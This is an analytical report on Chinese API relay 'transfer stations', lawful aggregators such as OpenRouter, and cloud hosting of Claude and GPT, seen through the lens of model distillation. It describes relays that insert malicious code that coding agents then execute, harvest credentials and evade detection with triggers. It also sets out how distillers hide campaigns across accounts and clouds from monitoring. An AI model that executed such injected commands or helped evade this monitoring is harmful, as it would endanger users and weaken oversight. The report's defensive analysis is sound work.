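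The cheapest stations may also make money by selling logs of their users' conversations. A relay can store every prompt and answer, and records of programming work are useful training data because they show real problems, the model's attempts and which solutions the user accepted. Several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from selling these logs and that cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers. Lawfare instead calls the logs "a happy by-product" of the resale business.

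The evidence for log sales is thin. Qian calls systematic harvesting unverified, although she later writes that user data "demonstrably" reaches buyers. She points to collections of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China News Weekly that some people package complete conversations and sell them to model developers. Neither Qian nor Shao identifies a buyer or documents a sale. If such sales happen at scale, a laboratory could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. Anthropic would see only programmers doing their own work, without the repeated prompts that revealed the campaigns it disclosed in 2026.

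### What relays do to their customers

A relay operator can alter answers as well as read them. This is most dangerous for users of coding agents, because the agent runs the commands it receives with the user's permissions. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested how often operators abuse this ability. They bought access to 28 relays from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, collected 400 free ones from public communities, and planted decoy credentials to see whether anyone would use them.

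| Behaviour | Relays |
|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into answers | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used decoy Amazon cloud credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a researcher's private key | 1 |

Nine relays out of 428 is about 2%, a small share, but a programmer who uses a relay every day risks a serious loss. The true figure could be higher, since two relays had triggers designed to evade detection and might have appeared harmless during much of a test. The rate for paid relays is much less certain, because one more or one fewer bad relay among the 28 would change it considerably.

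An honest operator can pass on the same risk by buying access from a dishonest supplier. To measure this, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and set up poorly secured relays as bait. Other people soon sent about two billion billed tokens through the bait relays. The traffic included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and these exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking the user for approval.

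Customers can protect themselves only in part. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that software that screened answers for anomalies caught 89% of plain code insertions but only about half of the disguised ones. Developers could provide better protection by signing each answer cryptographically, so that the customer's software could check that nobody had changed it. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that does this.

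Model substitution is a harder fraud to notice. A customer may pay for Anthropic's Opus and receive answers from one of its cheaper models, or from a Chinese one. Qian reports that researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 relays and found widespread substitution. On a set of medical questions, Google's official service for Gemini 2.5 scored 83.82%, while access sold under the same name scored 37.00%. Different settings might explain a gap of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points.

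Some relays also overcharge for tokens. Developers give a large discount on text that a model has recently processed for the same account. When a relay moves a customer from one account to another, the customer pays full price to send the same text again. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the operator switched accounts to avoid bans or to raise the bill.

Substitution is also a problem for distillers. A laboratory that buys 10 million answers through a dishonest relay may train on the output of a model weaker than its own.

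### Shops, hosts and payment firms

Taobao and Xianyu, both owned by Alibaba, could remove the most visible sellers. The leading Claude reseller that CNAS found on such platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. China's E-Commerce Law requires platforms to verify their merchants and act against listings for illegal services, and Qian says that AI services without a government filing and security assessment are illegal. Claude has sold well on Taobao since 2025 despite supposed censorship by the platform and the government. Removing every seller from Taobao and Xianyu would still leave those on Telegram, where *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* also found accounts for sale.

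A hosting company knows who rents a server and how much data passes through it, but encryption normally hides the prompts. The company can close a relay once someone identifies it. Team Cymru gave the addresses it found to the affected AI providers, which can block them or look for the accounts behind them. However, hundreds of networks are involved, so an operator can move to another host. CNAS warns that blocking whole networks would also cut off legitimate businesses.

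Payment firms are harder to avoid than any single host, because a station has to collect money from its customers. In the Chainalysis survey, 40% of the resellers accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The others relied on conventional payments, and WeChat and Alipay are the obvious choices in China. Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it links to China rose after US companies released new models, though it could not confirm why.

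CNAS wants the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, to issue an advisory telling financial institutions to treat transfer stations as a crime risk. Banks already have to report suspected money laundering, and payments for fraudulent credentials may qualify. An advisory could therefore make it harder to buy accounts and servers abroad, but it would have little direct effect on a student in Shanghai who pays a local reseller 50 yuan through WeChat.

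### Carriers and governments

CloseAI and another large operator, BianXie AI, route traffic over networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom, according to CNAS's summary of *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a report by the US House Select Committee on China. The US Federal Communications Commission revoked the two state-owned carriers' operating authority on national security grounds in 2021 and 2022. The committee reported in *Stranger Pings* (2026) that they still have extensive unregulated operations in the United States.

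CNAS notes that Chinese law requires carriers to cooperate with the security services, and concludes that prompts and answers reach companies answerable to the Communist Party. That conclusion is too broad, because carriers can see which addresses communicate and how much they send but cannot ordinarily read encrypted text. The relay operator can read it, and an operator in China must also cooperate with the security services. The use of state-owned carriers does not suggest that they take part in the trade, since most internet traffic in China crosses one.

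Hong Kong and Singapore both have criminal laws against fraud and unauthorised computer access, which could apply to transfer stations that rely on stolen cards or false credentials. It is less clear whether these laws cover a reseller who shares a subscription he has paid for. CNAS says enforcement is uneven in the places where transfer stations operate. It recommends sending those governments formal diplomatic requests, offering them technical help, and requesting legal assistance against specific operators.

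Chinese authorities have done more, but mainly for their own reasons. On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, the country's intelligence and counter-espionage agency, warned the public about relays that leak or sell data, substitute models and install backdoors. The ministry also credited relays with filling a gap in the market, according to the text of its notice in CCTV News' *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026). It advised people to choose authorised platforms and did not tell them to stop using foreign models, but it objected to relays that send users' data abroad without the required security assessment. Any relay to a model hosted in the United States must send data abroad, so strict enforcement of that rule could close much of the market.

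Police have detained at least one operator. In May 2026 a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi announced that he was closing his station after 37 days in criminal detention for obtaining model access illegally. He was out on bail and expected a conviction. His revenue had grown from 3,000 yuan a month to over 50,000 by the third month, according to TMTPost's *AI中转站的生死一梦*. The news led other operators to close, and some wholesale suppliers began requiring their resellers to have an internet business licence.

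The legal risk depends on how an operator gets access. Xinzhiyuan says that using relays breaches Anthropic's terms but not any country's law. Shao disagrees in cases where operators reverse-engineer a developer's software to get past its security checks, because Chinese courts could treat that as illegal intrusion into a computer system.

Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the country's internet regulator had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by September as part of a wider campaign against AI misuse. The campaign's stated targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to children, so the total does not measure action against relays. Qian judged in May that the government was not especially motivated to stop developers from using US models.

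### Who pays for a crackdown

Anthropic closed many accounts without warning in late June and early July 2026, including individual and team subscriptions, according to Xinzhiyuan. It had also put a hidden check in Claude Code. When a user had set a custom relay address, the check read the computer's time zone and marked requests from users who appeared to be in certain regions. After a security researcher exposed the check, an Anthropic employee confirmed it, called it an experiment and said the company would remove it.

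Ordinary users have the fewest ways to recover from such measures. A large company may have a foreign subsidiary or a cloud contract, although Anthropic is now trying to close those routes too. A student loses the account and any money left in it. Customers of a failed station can also lose their deposits, and Guapi said he could not afford to repay his customers. If the more careful operators leave, those who remain may be the most willing to use stolen cards or sell logs.

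Some of the harm falls on people who have never used Claude. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for someone else. Criminals can reuse the recruits' faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving those who sold their identities in legal trouble. Stricter identity checks make such recruits more valuable.

US developers can reply that these customers knowingly break the terms of service, and that their traffic makes distillation campaigns harder to detect. CNAS stresses the second point because ordinary demand pays for the accounts and servers that a laboratory can then rent. But that demand also makes the trade resilient. Lawfare expects resellers to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban, and considers direct action against particular AI companies a more promising deterrent. Such action, however, would become entangled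 in the whole US–China trade relationship.

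## OpenRouter and other lawful aggregators

OpenRouter, a company based in New York, relays customers' requests much as a transfer station does, but it operates openly and requires its customers to follow the developers' rules.

### The path of a request

An OpenRouter customer opens an account and buys credits. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow single purchases of $5 to $25,000, paid through Stripe or in cryptocurrency through Coinbase. The customer puts an OpenRouter key into a program, which can then request any model on offer in the same format.

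When a request arrives, OpenRouter checks the customer's key and balance and chooses a host. Popular models often have several hosts. Claude, for example, is available from Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. Nous Research's *Provider Routing*, a guide for users of its Hermes Agent software, explains that customers can favour hosts by price, speed or quality, or require particular ones. OpenRouter then normally replaces the customer's key with its own credentials, sends the request from its own servers, returns the answer and deducts the price from the customer's credits.

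If OpenRouter divides a laboratory's requests for Claude among Anthropic, Amazon and Google, each host sees only some of them, all under OpenRouter's account. Heavy, round-the-clock traffic would look suspicious on a consumer's account but is normal on OpenRouter's. A host that closed the account would block requests from OpenRouter's other customers as well as the laboratory's.

### What OpenRouter requires and records

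OpenRouter's customers also agree to the terms of each model they use, so a laboratory that uses Claude through its own OpenRouter account has accepted Anthropic's ban on training competing models.

Some developers exclude certain countries or organisations from using their models. OpenRouter bars excluded customers from using those models, including through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. Customers may not resell API access, misrepresent their identity or open several accounts to get around usage limits. OpenRouter can demand information to confirm that a customer is complying with a developer's terms. It can suspend a customer if it reasonably suspects them of breaking those terms or if the model's provider asks it to.

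These clauses give OpenRouter most of the powers it would need to act against distillers, but they do not require it to look for them. The company reserves the right to screen prompts and says it has no duty to control them.

OpenRouter tries to tell the model's provider which country each request came from, though it warns that this is not always accurate. A customer in Shanghai who connects through a VPN server in Tokyo might appear to be in Japan. OpenRouter's terms don't describe sending any other detail about the customer with a request. CNAS's claim that a Chinese company's traffic looks to the host like any other OpenRouter traffic should therefore be true only when the company has hidden its location.

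By default, OpenRouter does not keep prompts after processing them, apart from temporary storage for features such as large batches. It uses a model to sort prompts into categories for its public usage rankings, but does not link the categories to accounts. Customers can opt in to logging, which gives OpenRouter a permanent licence to use their prompts and answers and to sell them in anonymised form.

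Anthropic and OpenRouter therefore each hold only part of the evidence of a campaign. If Anthropic notices 10,000 similar grading prompts from OpenRouter, it has the text but cannot tell whether one customer or fifty sent them. OpenRouter has the accounts and the usage records for billing, but usually not the text. Anthropic could give OpenRouter the times of the requests, and OpenRouter could then look for the accounts that sent them.

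### A filter for permitted distillation

OpenRouter's documentation page *Distillation* describes a filter for customers who want to train models on the answers they buy. OpenRouter labels the models whose developers have explicitly allowed this. If a customer adds the setting "enforce_distillable_text" to a request, OpenRouter sends the request only to a labelled model, or returns an error message if none is available.

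The filter helps companies build a training set legally without comparing dozens of licences, although OpenRouter offers the labels on a "best-effort basis" and advises customers to check the licences themselves. Customers can also leave the filter off. As CNAS points out, it relies on voluntary compliance and would not stop a determined distiller.

A compulsory filter would not solve this, because OpenRouter does not know what a customer will do with an answer. The filter would withhold every unlabelled model from all customers, including programmers who only want help with a bug.

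Infron, another aggregator, has a setting with the same name, which its *Inference Provider Routing* lists as off by default. Infron's default settings also allow it to use hosts that may store customers' data.

Nous Portal, a gateway that Hermes Agent users can choose instead of OpenRouter, gives customers less control because it decides centrally where to send requests for each model and ignores their preferences. A gateway run this way could in principle send all of one customer's requests for a model to the same host, which would make a campaign easier to spot, but the customer would be unable to pick a cheaper or more private host.

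### OpenAI's memorandum to Congress

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memorandum titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI" (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). According to a Reuters story in The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers and other ways that mask their source", and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

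Taipei Times (2026) reports that the finding came from an internal review at OpenAI. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of relying on unauthorised resellers.

OpenAI's memorandum does not identify the routers it mentions, which could be lawful aggregators, transfer stations or private relays. Since OpenAI mentioned unauthorised resellers separately, it may have meant something other than transfer stations. But it called the routers "obfuscated", which is an odd description of OpenRouter, because OpenRouter sends requests under its own name. The memorandum is therefore weak evidence that lawful aggregators carried DeepSeek's traffic. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is clearer, because it lists aggregators and transfer stations as separate routes.

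Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, quotes OpenAI's recommendation that the government work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". The quoted recommendation does not single out aggregators. Mahmood supports government standards developed with industry, and he notes that enforcement is difficult partly because companies want to allow some distillation.

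### The case for customer checks

CNAS argues that an aggregator can connect fragments of a campaign that individual hosts cannot, and can link them to a customer. Aggregators have little financial reason to do so. CNAS wants US aggregators to join developers and clouds in a forum for sharing warning signs. It also wants the Commerce Department to place foreign aggregators on the Entity List if they have carried distillation traffic and lack adequate customer checks.

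CNAS is inconsistent about aggregators' incentives. It says that they have no formal relationship with developers that would put pressure on them, but also that their dependence on US models gives them "concrete incentives to cooperate". The second claim is more convincing, because OpenRouter acknowledges in its terms that each provider has sole control over access to its model, and an aggregator without Claude or GPT would lose much of its appeal.

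OpenAI has since begun to use this leverage. Since 20 November 2026, it has required services that give others direct access to its models, such as model routers and AI gateways, to get its approval. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) reports that approval requires a service to maintain safeguards consistent with OpenAI's, investigate possible violations and help enforce bans, so that banned users cannot move to another service. A company that only uses GPT inside its own app does not need approval.

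Huxiu expects b.ai, a service founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, to be among those most affected. Less than six months after its launch, b.ai had more than two million users and had handled as many as 18.7 billion tokens in a day. Its customers log in with a blockchain account and can pay anonymously. Huxiu thinks b.ai will have to change these practices substantially or stop offering GPT.

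Bans across services work only if each service can recognise the same person. A distiller who returns with a new email address and payment card may look like a new customer. Huxiu says that OpenAI will use an identifier called SafetyID to help hold users accountable. If each customer had a stable identifier, OpenAI could separate one customer's requests from the rest of an aggregator's traffic without learning the customer's name. The identifier's reliability would depend on how well the aggregator had checked who opened the account.

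The distinction between a gateway and an app may also be hard to apply. A chat app that passes its users' prompts to GPT almost unchanged gives them much the same access as a gateway does.

### Costs, privacy and competition

Identity checks are expensive compared with what an aggregator earns from a small customer. If an aggregator keeps 5% of what customers spend and pays $1.50 for each check, the check would use up its income from a customer's first $30. Many people who spend $5 to try a new model would not be worth checking, and some would leave rather than upload a passport. Easy access is most of what an aggregator sells. Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance making their products easy to access against preventing misuse.

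Checking only large customers would be cheaper, since 5% of a $25,000 purchase is $1,250. But a distiller can spread its spending over many accounts. In the campaign Anthropic described in June, each account sent about 1,150 requests. At Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, those requests would cost roughly $115 to $290 per account. A check that began at $1,000 of spending would miss the average account. The aggregator would also have to look for groups of accounts that behaved alike or shared a payment method.

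Privacy is a more serious objection, because some of the hosts behind OpenRouter have mishandled data. Researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake Amazon cloud credentials, so the researchers could trace any use of the credentials to the prompt they came from. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), published by anoni.net, reports that at least three AI providers showed signs of leaking data.

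OpenRouter dropped three hosts in response. It also removed 125 endpoints (a host's connection points for particular models), some only as a precaution, from its list of endpoints that do not retain data. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company notified customers who may have been affected and that the research did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

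A leak from one of these hosts exposes a customer's prompts, but often not the customer's name unless the prompts reveal it. If aggregators had to pass names to every host, a single breach could expose both. An aggregator could avoid this by checking identities itself and giving hosts only a code for each customer. OpenRouter's response to the incident is also some evidence that aggregators can police their suppliers. It removed hosts within days of the researchers' report and is adapting their method for continuous testing.

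Customer information is also commercially valuable, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell access directly and compete with aggregators for the same customers. A list of OpenRouter's heaviest Claude users would help Anthropic find suspicious accounts, but it would also help Anthropic's sales staff. CNAS proposes legal protection for information sharing that would not cover legitimate users' personal information or unrelated commercial secrets.

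Huxiu suggests that OpenAI's approval requirements could also protect established aggregators such as OpenRouter from smaller rivals. An aggregator that offers models from twenty developers could eventually face twenty different sets of rules, which a large company can handle more easily. Small hosts that depend on aggregators to find customers could lose out too.

### Moving to self-hosted software

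A customer who dislikes an aggregator's checks can switch to self-hosted software such as LiteLLM, and then there is no aggregator to place a duty on. OpenAI's approval rule presumably does not apply to a firm that runs LiteLLM only for its own staff, because the firm does not offer access to anyone else.

LiteLLM replaces the convenience of an aggregator, but it does not supply accounts. The user needs credentials from each host.

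| | OpenRouter | LiteLLM, run by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Account that the host sees | Usually OpenRouter's | The user's own, or one the user has bought |
| Who can see one user's requests to all hosts | OpenRouter | Only the user |
| Who can check the user's identity | OpenRouter | Each host, when the user opens an account |

If an honest business moved from OpenRouter to LiteLLM, Anthropic would therefore see the company's account and could apply its own checks. A distiller that moved would no longer be hidden among OpenRouter's other traffic, though each host would still see only part of its campaign. CNAS notes that to hide again, the distiller would have to combine LiteLLM with purchased credentials, transfer stations or an anonymising network such as Tor.

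A laboratory that already deals with transfer stations can easily get these substitutes, so checks at OpenRouter would probably cause it little trouble. The checks would hinder a small team without such contacts more, because it would have to find a seller and risk bans, substituted models and stolen data.

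## Claude and GPT on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds

Many businesses buy Claude and GPT from a cloud provider they already use, because the models then come under an existing bill, contract and security review. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell both families of models. The three companies have different arrangements for running them, and whoever runs a model can normally read the prompts.

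### Who runs the model

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), itself runs the models on Amazon Bedrock. It keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Amazon also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which appears on the same bill as Bedrock but which Anthropic operates. AWS warns customers that Anthropic processes their data on this platform outside AWS's boundary. Anthropic also sets the platform's usage limits, while AWS sets them on Bedrock.

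Google sells Claude through Vertex AI, which it now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google manages usage limits, billing and customer data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

Microsoft Foundry offers GPT and Claude under different arrangements. Microsoft runs the GPT models on its own servers and promises customers that their prompts and answers are "NOT available to OpenAI". Claude customers sign in through Microsoft and pay Microsoft, but Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor, meaning that it handles the data on the customer's behalf.

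| Model and cloud | Who runs it | Text kept for abuse checks | Staff who may read it | Text that reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS | All, for up to 30 days | AWS, if flagged | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | AWS | None | None | None |
| GPT on Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | None | None |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Google | All, for up to 30 days | Google, if flagged | Google's and Anthropic's accounts conflict |
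| GPT on Foundry | Microsoft | A sample, if monitoring finds signs of abuse | Microsoft | None |
| Claude Fable on Foundry | Anthropic | All, for at least 30 days | Anthropic, if flagged | All |

Some large customers have exemptions from these standard rules. AWS may also store, review and report suspected images of child sexual abuse, whichever model a customer uses.

### Amazon's promise

AWS promises on its main Bedrock security page that "inputs and outputs are never shared with model providers", but for three days in June 2026 that was not true of Anthropic's newest models.

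Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Customers who wanted it on Bedrock had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting, which allowed AWS to send their prompts and answers to Anthropic. AWS said in its launch announcement that Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review. The software news site InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) that no other setting would work. On 12 June, AWS withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control directive.

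Fable is now back on Bedrock under a different rule. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps all Fable prompts and answers on its own systems for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. The old setting still exists but no longer causes sharing. The promise not to share content with model providers therefore holds for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, although in its technical documentation AWS says more cautiously that it does not share such content "today".

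AWS runs automated checks on the stored Fable traffic, and its staff may read what the checks flag. For OpenAI's commercial models, AWS stores only traffic that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) has flagged. AWS stores no text from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the checks may look for breaches of the model developer's terms as well as Amazon's own. If they find a possible breach, AWS may email the account holder to ask for an explanation. It can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the terms or does not reply. The email is useful to a customer whose credentials have been stolen, but a distiller would learn from it that AWS was suspicious and could move its requests to another account.

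### Google's and Microsoft's checks

Google Cloud keeps the most text from the models it calls "Advanced AI", which include all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. It stores every prompt and response for these models for up to 30 days and scans them with automated tools. Google employees may read flagged prompts and ask the customer about them, and Google can suspend an account for severe or repeated abuse.

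These rules cover recent Opus and Sonnet models only when customers use them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In May 2026, Google Cloud did not log prompts to other companies' models by default. A laboratory that distilled an ordinary Opus model through Google might therefore have left account and billing records but no logged text.

Google is more lenient with its own models. For most of them, it logs prompts only after a classifier detects something suspicious, and can then keep them for up to 90 days. Large customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

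Google Cloud customers who want to use Advanced AI must accept an extra contract, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, for each project. It authorises Google to store their text outside their own account, combine it for analysis and have staff review it where necessary. Google may do this to detect breaches of its own policies and of "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". That wording appears broad enough to cover a developer's ban on training competing models. The right to combine data matters because distillers spread their requests over many accounts.

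It is unclear how much of this text Anthropic receives. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software examines the data on Google's servers, since Google says that model providers run automated tools on the logs. Alternatively, Google's instruction may be out of date, because it names only the first versions of the two models, which launched when Amazon had a similar sharing requirement.

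Microsoft monitors the use of GPT for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its terms. When it finds some, an AI model reviews a sample of the customer's prompts and answers without storing them. If a person needs to review the text, Microsoft stores it, and an employee can open particular requests with a manager's approval. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees must also be located there.

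Some of Microsoft's larger customers can apply to opt out of storage and human review. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft can slow or suspend an account if it detects severe or recurring abuse. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again.

Anthropic does the equivalent work for Claude on Foundry. Customers can choose to run some models on Microsoft's infrastructure, and any text that Anthropic retains then stays there too. But according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. In April 2026, Microsoft also told customers that it would give Anthropic their contact details and usage volume.

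### What the developer cannot see

Suppose a laboratory opens 1,000 accounts with Anthropic and another 1,000 on Bedrock, and each account sends 26 grading requests a day. Anthropic might notice 26,000 similar requests a day on its own service and close the accounts that sent them. It would not see the other 26,000, which AWS would have to detect separately, perhaps without knowing that Anthropic had just banned the same customer for the same prompts.

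AWS's task is harder for requests to models such as Opus 4.8. It can check each request as it arrives and look at account details, payments and traffic volumes, but it has no stored text to search if it later becomes suspicious. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June ran until 5 June, four days before Fable 5 appeared, so if any of it went through Bedrock, AWS would have kept none of the prompts.

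The new retention rule would not have changed this for most of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only versions of Fable and Mythos, which the company considers more dangerous if misused. A laboratory might prefer to distil those because they are stronger, but Opus 5.5, which is not on the list, would still be useful to distil.

CNAS uses Amazon's promise as its main example of how privacy commitments can hide distillation from developers. Its concern is justified for Bedrock and for GPT on Foundry, but much less so for Claude on Foundry, where Anthropic receives the requests itself and can look for the same patterns as on its own service. A customer's zero-retention agreement for an older model would still limit how far back Anthropic could search.

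Amazon's promise covers only prompts and answers, so AWS could still tell Anthropic that 1,000 accounts had opened on the same day and shared a payment card. Privacy law and AWS's other commitments might restrict even that. Developers can also build some defences into the service, so that they work on every cloud. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one such defence, a check on reused reasoning that applies to accounts on all three clouds.

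### The dispute over keeping prompts

Anthropic argues that it cannot detect some kinds of misuse by examining one request at a time. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A spying operation may divide its work among many accounts so that each request looks harmless. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves have misused credentials stolen from businesses, which is hard to spot without a record of what those businesses normally do.

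Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule mainly because of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the same argument applies to distillation, since repeated requests are the evidence of a campaign. A developer that cannot compare requests over time has to rely on the cloud provider to do it, and the provider has less to lose if it misses a campaign.

Customers mainly object that they chose a cloud so that the developer would not receive their data. InfoQ quotes Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, who wrote that Bedrock's whole value was as a neutral place between businesses and model developers. If prompts went to Anthropic, he argued, Bedrock would offer the same thing as Anthropic's own service with fewer features. Securosis also criticised the lack of warning. Anyone with a suitable key could accept the new terms for an entire account before the company's security team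 had heard of them.

This objection still applies if there is a promise not to train on the data. A hospital that sends patient records to Bedrock needs a specific legal agreement with every company that handles them, and its agreement with Amazon might not cover Anthropic. Other regulated businesses would have to amend contracts and update their lists of suppliers with access to personal data. Microsoft sells Claude but had similar concerns as a customer. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* links Microsoft's restrictions on its own use of the model to the 30-day rule, and notes that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

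European companies also worry about where their data goes. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that when Claude became generally available on Foundry in mid-2026, a consultant said a big Dutch bank would not allow its use there. Microsoft could guarantee processing within the European Union for GPT but not for Claude. Anthropic's documentation still lists only worldwide or US processing on Foundry.

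Some Europeans object in particular to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic are all American, so the law is a weak reason to prefer Amazon or Microsoft to Anthropic, though it is a better reason to limit how many companies hold a copy of the data.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. A business can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the data and send any warnings to the business, whose staff decide what to do, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without data retention, an exemption that AWS says will end on 31 December 2026.

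*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat after pressure from businesses and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. A developer that insists on keeping more customer data than its rivals do may lose customers to them, even if it has good security reasons.

The compromise works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose key has been stolen, because the customer has good reason to act on a warning. But if the customer is itself distilling Claude, the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing which customers are eligible. It also keeps its real-time classifiers running and can withdraw the arrangement after misuse. The system's protection against distillation therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's judgment of the customer at the start.

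### Terms that follow the model

Customers who buy Claude through a cloud provider must still follow Anthropic's rules. Google states that Anthropic's commercial terms, or another agreement with Anthropic, govern the use of Claude on its platform. Microsoft has customers agree to Anthropic's terms when they first buy Claude on Foundry. AWS can suspend a customer for breaking the terms that apply to a model. A laboratory that uses Claude on any of these clouds to train a competing model without permission therefore risks losing its access, just as it would on Anthropic's own service.

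Google has also tried to extend these obligations to companies that resell its cloud. A reseller that supplies Advanced AI under its own contract must impose equivalent monitoring terms on its customer and give Google the right to enforce them. This helps with authorised resellers, but a transfer station that has bought its accounts with false details is unlikely to pass the terms on.

Country bans are harder to enforce on a cloud. A programmer in Shanghai can rent a server in Frankfurt, sign in to it remotely and have it send requests to Claude. The requests then come from Germany, and from a network that thousands of ordinary businesses use. The cloud provider may still know that a Chinese company pays for the server, but the company can hide that by paying through a foreign subsidiary with a local bank account.

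Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 was meant to deal with such subsidiaries. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, the firm cannot use Claude, even though Singapore is a supported country. The firm would pass the rule's 50% test if the stake were 45%. Enforcing the rule requires company records rather than an internet address, and a shareholder may hold its stake through several other companies. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider deals directly with the customer, so it is better placed than Anthropic to ask for these records. The reports that ByteDance and Ant Group reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services suggest that such checks have not always worked.

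A cloud provider may also follow a different regional policy from the developer's. In July 2024, OpenAI cut off access to its API from China, but Microsoft, which decided whom to serve on Azure, continued to offer OpenAI's models to some customers there. A Chinese business that lost access to GPT through OpenAI could therefore still have obtained it lawfully through Azure.

Developers can now demand more from clouds. AWS says that some developers require it to carry out human review as a condition of offering their models, and that it reviews Fable traffic for this reason. Anthropic was therefore able to impose a monitoring duty on Amazon by contract without receiving the prompts. It could in principle negotiate a similar duty to look for distillation or check who owns a customer. Some agreements may already include such a duty, but CNAS finds that complex commercial arrangements between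 clouds and developers can make it unclear who is responsible for stopping a distillation campaign.

### What the clouds stand to gain or lose

Cloud providers earn more when customers use more tokens, including customers who are distilling, but the amounts are small by their standards. If exchanges are as long as Lambert assumes, the 28.8 million in Anthropic's June letter would contain 290 to 720 billion tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, a cloud that carried the entire campaign would have taken in about $3 million to $7 million, some of which it would have had to share with the developer or spend on computing.

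The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs* puts Amazon's investments in 2026 at up to $25 billion more in Anthropic and up to $50 billion in OpenAI. If distillation seriously reduced the value of either company, Amazon would lose much more than it could earn from distillers' fees. Distillers also target Google's own Gemini models, which gives Google another reason to care.

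A stronger reason for a cloud to hold back is the risk of driving away honest customers. Banks and hospitals buy storage and computing as well as AI, and some might leave a cloud that inspected their prompts too freely. A missed distillation campaign mostly harms the developer, while an intrusive search or a mistaken suspension hurts the cloud.

The clouds also sell models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which adds to this difference. If a customer switches from Claude to a cheaper Chinese model on the same cloud, Anthropic loses the sale but the cloud keeps the customer. Anyone can download these models' weights, so a cloud that refused to host them would mostly send business to its competitors. A cloud that hosts them can profit from the products of distillation, though hosting them does not make it complicit in the distillation itself.

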